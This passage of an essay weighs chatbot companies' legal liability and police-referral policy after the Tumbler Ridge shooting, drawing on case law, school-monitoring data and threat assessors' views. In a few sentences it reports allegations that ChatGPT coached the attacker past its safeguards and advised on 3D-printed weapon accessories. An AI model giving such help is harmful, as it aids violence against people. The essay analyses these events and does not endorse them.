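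A chatbot company has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection because its own model writes the reply. The law protects a service only from liability for other people's information, and anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as a provider of it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection. OpenAI can argue that the model learnt from other people's writing and that the user supplied the violent premise. That argument might work when ChatGPT repeats a passage from a website, but it is much less convincing when ChatGPT has written a new scene in a massacre.

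OpenAI nevertheless cited Section 230 in November 2025, in its response to the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT (Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case*). No appeals court appears to have decided whether the law covers a chatbot's replies. If it doesn't, OpenAI could still use the First Amendment half of the *Patterson* ruling as an argument, but a New York state court's ruling wouldn't bind a federal judge in California.

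Section 230 is even less likely to block the duty-to-warn claim. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a modelling website knew two men were using it to find victims to drug and rape, and failed to warn its members. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't block her claim, because the company could have given a warning without removing or editing anyone's posts. That ruling binds the court hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases. But it doesn't create a duty to warn, and Internet Brands had learnt about the men from an outside source, not by reading users' messages.

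### If looking creates liability

A rule that made companies liable only for dangers their staff had recognised could discourage them from looking for any. 정 describes the paradox that a company that examines users' conversations may bear more responsibility than one that sees nothing. Suppose two chatbot companies have the same dangerous user. Reviewers at the first read his messages, argue about them by email and decide not to call the police. The second uses software that refuses his requests, and nobody there reads his messages. If he kills someone, the victims' lawyers can use the first company's emails as evidence, while the second company can truthfully deny having known about the danger.

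Online services faced this problem in the 1990s, when moderating content could make them liable for it. In 1991 a federal judge in New York held that CompuServe was not liable for a libel on its service, because it had not reviewed the material. In 1995 a state judge in New York held that its rival Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, largely to remove that risk.

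AI companies are unlikely to stop monitoring users altogether, because they need to catch fraud and child abuse and don't want their products linked to a massacre. But they could easily arrange to know less. Software could ban violent users without a person reading their messages. Managers could discourage reviewers from writing down their doubts, or ask lawyers to run the difficult discussions so that the company could try to keep them confidential. Each change would leave the number of bans the same but make it less likely that anyone would consider calling the police.

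*Tarasoff* offers some evidence about how people respond to such a duty. One dissenting justice predicted that patients would stop confiding in therapists and violence would increase. According to GoodTherapy, the ruling changed psychotherapy less than some had feared. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared homicide rates in states with different laws and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. That seems too large to be the effect of the duty alone, since people who have confided a plan to kill to a therapist probably account for only a small share of homicides. Therapists also can't avoid hearing what their patients say, while a chatbot company can choose whether anyone reads a conversation, so the duty should give the company a stronger incentive not to know.

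The incentive depends on the exact rule.

| Rule | A company whose staff read flagged chats | A company whose staff read nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A duty only when staff recognise a danger | Victims can sue if it stays silent | Victims can't sue over the lack of a warning |
| A duty that also covers dangers the company should have recognised | Victims can sue over dangers it saw or carelessly missed | Victims can sue if a reasonable company would have looked |
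| Immunity for every company | Victims can't sue over the lack of a warning | Victims can't sue over the lack of a warning |
| Immunity only for companies that look and follow a set procedure | Victims can't sue if it followed the procedure | Victims can sue |

The *Tarasoff* court chose a version of the rule in the second row, since a therapist can be liable for missing a danger that a competent colleague would have noticed. Justice Stanley Mosk objected to this standard because psychiatrists were poor at predicting violence. His objection is even stronger for companies that have to find a few dangerous people among hundreds of millions. After an attack, a jury would see the killer's messages but not the thousands of similar ones from people who hurt nobody, so a company could look careless for missing almost any warning sign. Companies might respond by scanning more widely and reporting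 anyone who could later embarrass them.

정 accepts that companies can't give up detection and argues that they should settle beforehand who decides, how specific and imminent a threat must be, and how staff record their reasons in a form that nobody can alter later. Those records would make it much easier to judge a decision like the one in June 2025. But they would also give plaintiffs better evidence against the most conscientious company, so its lawyers may resist keeping them unless the law offers something in return.

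A law could give chatbot companies conditional immunity, similar to what California gives therapists. A therapist there who makes reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police is protected from a lawsuit over the threat. The law for chatbot companies could protect those whose trained staff read serious cases, record their reasons and refer users who meet a published threshold to the police. If the threshold were a bad one, the law would protect companies for carefully following bad rules.

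The product claim also reduces the legal advantage of not reading users' conversations. A company that reads none can still be liable for what its chatbot wrote, and it will find it harder to discover that the chatbot has been coaching users past its safeguards. If courts treat chatbots as products, every company will have a financial reason to look for conversations that have gone wrong. But a company that finds one could fix the model without contacting the police about the user, so product liability can't replace a duty to warn.

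Conditional immunity has a drawback for victims. If OpenAI had followed an approved procedure in June 2025 and its staff had honestly concluded that Van Rootselaar fell below the threshold, the families could not have sued over its silence, even if the conclusion was wrong. Legislators could partly make up for this by having the companies pay into a compensation fund, which would help families without making them prove that a reviewer had been careless.

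## The case for and against referring more users

If a law protected companies that followed a published referral threshold, legislators would still have to choose the threshold. The Tumbler Ridge families and the government of British Columbia want companies to report more people. Civil libertarians worry about the people police would visit by mistake. Some ethicists would rather have an independent body review cases before the police do.

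### The argument for more referrals

One argument for referring more users is that a killing is irreversible, whereas police who visit a harmless person can apologise and leave. Cia Edmonds, Maya Gebala's mother, wrote to Sam Altman of "a loss that a simple phone call to the RCMP could have prevented", according to iPhone in Canada's *Tumbler Ridge Families Sue OpenAI in California Over Shooter Warnings* (2026). *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) reports that the province used almost the same words in its own lawsuit.

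One argument for referring more users is that a company doesn't have to be sure a user is dangerous, as long as the police could check something it can't. Mother Jones (2026) interviewed five leading threat assessors in the United States and Canada, and notes that before many mass shootings, relatives, teachers and colleagues had each seen warning signs that nobody put together. One assessor in American law enforcement said that organisations worry about making a wrongful report until "they talk themselves out of it".

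Chatbots may also leave the police less time to intervene. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, told the magazine that people can now put together a plan in minutes that they could not have made alone. If she is right, waiting for signs of an imminent attack is riskier than it used to be. But her evidence comes from casework, and nobody has measured whether attackers who use chatbots move faster.

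None of this requires companies to report everyone their software flags. British Columbia says OpenAI's leaders overruled investigators who wanted to call the police. A rule preventing managers from doing this would add only cases that trained people already find alarming. Even if it increased OpenAI's referrals tenfold, the company would make about 22 a day worldwide, which police forces could handle. Diab reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, obtained an assurance in March 2026 that OpenAI would re-examine past cases under its newer criteria. That review may lead to some more referrals.

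Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, wants the law to compel such reports, because a company that sets its own threshold faces no penalty for getting it wrong. (The lawsuits may yet impose one.)

### The argument for few referrals

Most people a company flags will never hurt anyone, and in the earlier worked example that was true even of most people left after human review. Michael German, a former FBI agent who investigated violent extremism, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that police have often mishandled the reports they received. He also thinks the companies should be liable if their products encourage people to do harm.

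OpenAI has argued that mistaken referrals hurt people. According to Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), the company told the Globe and Mail that officers who turn up unannounced could cause "distress" to a young person. The law firm, which represents the families, asks whether OpenAI gave equal weight to the risk of not reporting.

A police visit can do much worse than cause distress. In June 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore during a wellness check. He said she had come at him with a knife. Al-Sibai mentions a man whom American police killed in 2025 while he was in a psychotic crisis involving a chatbot. Police visits rarely end in death, but a chatbot company would be sending officers to people who are unusually likely to be angry, frightened or psychotic. Some of them would have just written about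 guns, and the officers would arrive expecting a possible killer.

Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer in Toronto, defends the word "imminent" in OpenAI's rule because a lower threshold would stigmatise people who had done nothing. But she concedes that the threshold may have been too high in the Tumbler Ridge case, according to Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* (2026).

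Another objection to referrals is that some governments could misuse them. Al-Sibai quotes Charles McGuinness, an AI developer who cited Edward Snowden's disclosures about American technology companies' cooperation with government surveillance. ChatGPT also has users in countries where the authorities treat a call to protest as a threat to public safety. Once a company has staff and procedures for sending conversations to the Canadian police, other governments can ask it to do the same for them. The company can refuse as long as referrals are voluntary, but if local law requires them, it may have to leave the country to avoid complying. The risk of misuse is therefore a much better argument against legal reporting duties than against voluntary referrals.

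### Would a tip have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attack?

The police already knew a lot about Jesse Van Rootselaar. Officers had answered mental health calls at her home and had sometimes taken her to hospital for assessment under the Mental Health Act, DW reported. In 2023 they came after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms, according to Mother Jones. Police had also seized guns "a couple of years" before the attack, but returned them after a successful court petition, Global News (2026) reported. Diab adds that the petitioner was the guns' lawful owner, not Van Rootselaar. She had no guns registered in her name, though she had once held a licence.

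Diab uses this history to argue against a reporting duty, since the professionals closest to her knew far more than OpenAI did. But no one has said publicly that the police knew she had written about a mass-casualty attack and enjoyed the thought of it. Officers responding to a teenager's mental health crisis may focus on whether she will hurt herself. Her messages would have given them a reason to ask whether she might hurt others, and about every gun she could reach.

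In June 2025 officers could have questioned her, sought another psychiatric assessment or tried to remove any guns in the home. The messages would have been stronger evidence for seizing guns than a list of mental health calls. But none of these steps was certain to work. Hospital staff had assessed her before and let her go home, and she could have told the police that she didn't mean it, as the Buffalo gunman had told his evaluators.

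The largest gap in the evidence concerns the guns. Authorities said the guns they had returned were not the ones used in the attack, Mother Jones reports. The FBI's complaint against James Bryant mentions a rifle that the RCMP had once confiscated, but the rifle's role is unclear. In September 2026, RCMP commissioner Mike Duheme was still withholding details of the firearms because of the continuing investigation (Bronskill, 2026, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*). Until the police say where the weapons came from and when she got them, nobody can know whether a search in June would have found them.

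A later tip would probably have been more useful. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises allegations that, in the months before the attack, ChatGPT advised the attacker on assembling 3D-printed weapon accessories and testing her gun's magazine. Officers who already knew the household could have acted on that immediately. But if she wrote those messages from her second account, a lower referral threshold alone would not have led to the tip.

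Edmonds and the province are right that a call "could have" prevented the attack. A call in June would have improved the odds of preventing it, perhaps substantially, but the evidence made public so far doesn't show that it would have done so.

### What happens after a tip or an alert

Police forces and AI companies publish little about what happens after a company refers a chatbot user to the police, so the best available evidence comes from American schools. Some run tip lines where students report each other, and others use software that scans what students write on school accounts.

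Colorado's tip line, Safe2Tell, received 31,177 reports in one school year, 90% of them from bystanders, according to Safe2Tell's *Annual Report 2024-2025 School Year* (2026). Only 2.2% were false reports made with malicious intent. The rest were not necessarily correct, because Safe2Tell counts a report as valid if the person made it in good faith. Investigators found 620 of 2,568 complaints about school staff to be unfounded. But a police officer in Steamboat Springs credits one tip with revealing a student who was planning a serious threat against others.

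The usual response is mild. Safe2Tell's *July 2026 Monthly Report* (2026), which covers a month when most schools were on holiday, lists the most common outcomes as 134 welfare checks, 133 calls to parents and 21 referrals to counselling.

Thulin and colleagues studied the Say Something tip line in 103 school districts and 156 charter schools in one southeastern state over four years. They credited it with 1,039 mental health interventions, 38 averted acts of violence and six prevented attacks, according to the review *Securing schools, protecting minds*. Sandy Hook Promise, the charity behind the line, counted 19 planned attacks prevented by its programmes across the country between 2018 and September 2025, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *California School Shooting Prevented by Anonymous Reporting System* (2025). Nobody can be sure how many of those students would have carried out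 their plans, but even if only a few would have, that is a strong result for a system that mostly leads to conversations.

Software has a worse record. Gaggle, which about 1,500 districts use, scans students' writing and sends possible problems to its own reviewers, who alert the school if they think the matter could be serious. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that school officials in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 alerts after this review and judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues. Over 200 came from homework. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) found that Gaggle sent alerts on nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about a tenth of the district, within a year. One of them had written a short story with a mildly violent scene.

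| System | Who notices the problem | Volume | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe2Tell, Colorado, 2024–25 | Mostly other students and adults | 31,177 reports | 2.2% were malicious false reports |
| Say Something, one state, 2019–23 | People who use the tip line | Not given in the review | 1,039 mental health interventions; six attacks prevented, by the study's count |
| Gaggle, Lawrence, ten months | Software, then company reviewers | Over 1,200 alerts | Almost two-thirds were non-issues |
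| Gaggle, Polk County, Florida, four years | Software, then company reviewers | Nearly 500 alerts | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

A friend who reports a threat usually knows the person and has chosen to speak up, whereas software reacts to words. Chatbot referrals also start with software, so the Gaggle results are probably a better guide to them than reports from friends. But those results may make chatbot companies look worse than they are, because Gaggle also looks for bullying and self-harm and passes on far milder material than OpenAI sends to the police.

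Lurye describes several arrests but gives no total. One is similar to a chatbot referral. A girl in Florida joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story, Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, 44% of teachers at schools with monitoring said that police had contacted at least one student because of an alert.

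In Tennessee, Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old who had answered her friends' teasing with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her that morning, and her family says that officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment", but Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The adults who knew the girl were best placed to see that she was joking, and the law left them little room to say so. The case is important for anyone drafting a similar duty for AI companies.

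Police can also fail to act on a good tip. About six weeks before the Parkland shooting, a woman close to Nikolas Cruz told the FBI's tip line that he had guns and might attack a school. Staff never passed her warning to the local office. More referrals would give tip line staff more to sort through to find the few tips as serious as hers.

### Whether people confide less when someone is watching

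Diab predicts that if users believe a chatbot could trigger a police report, their conversations "will inevitably change — or no longer take place". Some evidence from school monitoring supports this. Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, told Bryan and Lurye that she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period, once she learnt about Gaggle. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, about six in ten students at schools with monitoring said they didn't share their true thoughts online because of it.

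Experiments suggest the same thing. Lucas and colleagues (2014) found that people talking to an animated interviewer on a screen were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves if they believed a computer, rather than a person, was controlling it. Ford and colleagues (1997) played about 560 Californian teenagers a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would come back, compared with 62% when the promise had limits. A chatbot company that reads some conversations and refers a few users to the police is also offering only limited confidentiality.

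Ten percentage points is a real but limited loss, measured among teenagers who were imagining a visit to a doctor. None of these studies involved people who were thinking about killing someone. The effect may also depend on how the company explains its rules. A user who knows that OpenAI doesn't refer adults to the police for being suicidal has less to fear than one who has only read a headline about ChatGPT and the police.

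Monitoring can even make it easier to ask for help. A middle school student near Seattle, who may have been a victim of trafficking, wrote messages knowing that Gaggle would show them to a staff member.

The argument about chilled speech also depends on the assumption that the lost conversations would have done some good. That is much more plausible for a lonely person who wants to talk through a bad week than for someone rehearsing a massacre. In cases of the second kind, Ringrose sees "facilitated fixation", in which the chatbot gives a vulnerable person validation and tactical help. If fear of a referral stopped that person from using a chatbot, the company would lose a warning sign, but the person might also lose that validation and help. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

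### Whether dangerous users go elsewhere

Practitioners say bans often fail. One threat assessor with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people "work around an account ban and keep going" on all kinds of platforms. In a recent case, someone got past a ban, used a chatbot to quickly produce threatening material and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought OpenAI's ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by letting the user go to "some alternative chatbot".

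These accounts come from people who investigate the failures and who would never hear about a user who gave up after a ban. Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina told Q107 that he wants companies to release data on the people they have removed for threatening harm, including whether anyone followed up. Such data would show how many came back, though companies would have to cooperate to find those who had moved to a competitor. Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT, even though she could have run a model that nobody monitored.

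Some users can avoid monitoring without switching to another service. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through corporate plans, and a source in the AI industry told Mother Jones that companies rarely look at what those users write. One threat assessor had recently seen half a dozen cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible violence at work. Investigators found the chats only because they were already looking into the users for other reasons.

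Displacement of users to other chatbots is a stronger argument against bans than against referrals. A company can no longer monitor a banned user who switches to another chatbot, but if it has also given his name to the police, they can still visit him. Over time, though, a policy of more referrals would become less effective if people planning violence learnt to avoid the services that report users.

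### Sending cases to clinicians or a triage body first

A company that finds a worrying user could send the case to independent experts. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada's AI Regulation Failure*, proposes a digital safety commission staffed by trained threat assessors. They would decide whether to involve the police, which would avoid both a secret decision inside the company and an immediate armed response. Bélisle-Pipon objects that OpenAI left a clinical judgement to software engineers and content moderators. OpenAI has since brought in mental health and behavioural experts, but they still answer to the company.

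Diab objects that the commission would depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, and that it would be working from the same fragments of text as the companies. The first objection applies to any system that finds users through their chats. The second depends on what the commission may look up. If its staff could have checked police and health records, they would have had the context that OpenAI lacked, and might have connected Van Rootselaar's messages with her hospital stays and the guns. But the government would then be running an office that matches people's private writing with their medical history, and most of those people would be harmless. A narrower version would let the commission ask the local police a yes-or-no question, such as whether officers had ever removed guns from the user's address.

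Colorado's experience suggests that an extra step need not cause a long delay. Safe2Tell's analysts usually take less than two minutes to pass a report to a local team, which may include school staff, police and mental health workers. The study *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* recommends such teams, citing the Secret Service's view that they are the best way to prevent planned school attacks. They work partly because they can phone a student's teachers and parents. A 40-year-old who lives alone may have nobody comparable, and a commission in Ottawa would still have to find someone to visit him in person.

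That person need not be a police officer working alone. Vancouver, for example, has long sent out a car with an officer and a psychiatric nurse, but Tumbler Ridge has fewer than 2,500 residents and is a long way from any such service. Involving clinicians is not a guarantee either, since some had already assessed Van Rootselaar, though apparently without knowing what she had told ChatGPT.

A triage body makes most sense for cases that are credible but not urgent, such as the woman who bought a rifle four months before her custody hearing. The man parked outside his manager's house with a loaded gun should go straight to the police. (In the United States, company staff would also have to read each case first, or the commission's own reading might count as a government search.)

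Canada may try something like this. Giansante writes that Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations and decide whether to notify the police. As of late May 2026, OpenAI had not published a plan for keeping its promises to the government.

### What better evidence could settle

Much of the disagreement is about facts that companies and police could establish by following up a sample of cases, including some just below the current threshold for referral. If half of the users just below it turned out to be preparing an attack, German and Diab would presumably want more referrals. The case for lowering the threshold would be very weak if none of them were.

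Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 of the extra people referred would otherwise kill somebody, and that a police visit stops one in five of those. A thousand visits would then prevent one killing. If the visits went like Gaggle's alerts in Polk County, roughly 145 of the thousand people would be hospitalized against their will. Some of them would need it, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging. If an officer shot someone dead during one of the thousand visits, the policy would save no lives overall.

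If no visit put anyone in hospital, Edmonds would surely think saving one life was worth the 999 other visits. Someone who believes the state should stay out of private conversations might object even then. They disagree about how much an innocent person should have to bear for a stranger's safety, and neither is wrong about the numbers.

Two American school boards made opposite decisions about keeping Gaggle, which monitors students for signs of danger. In Durham, North Carolina, most staff found the software helpful in a trial, but the board dropped it in 2023 after hearing that an alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family. In Lawrence, where officials credit Gaggle with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, the district kept it despite the false alarms. Anne Costello, a member of the Lawrence board, said, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the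 greater good." A group of students has since sued the district.
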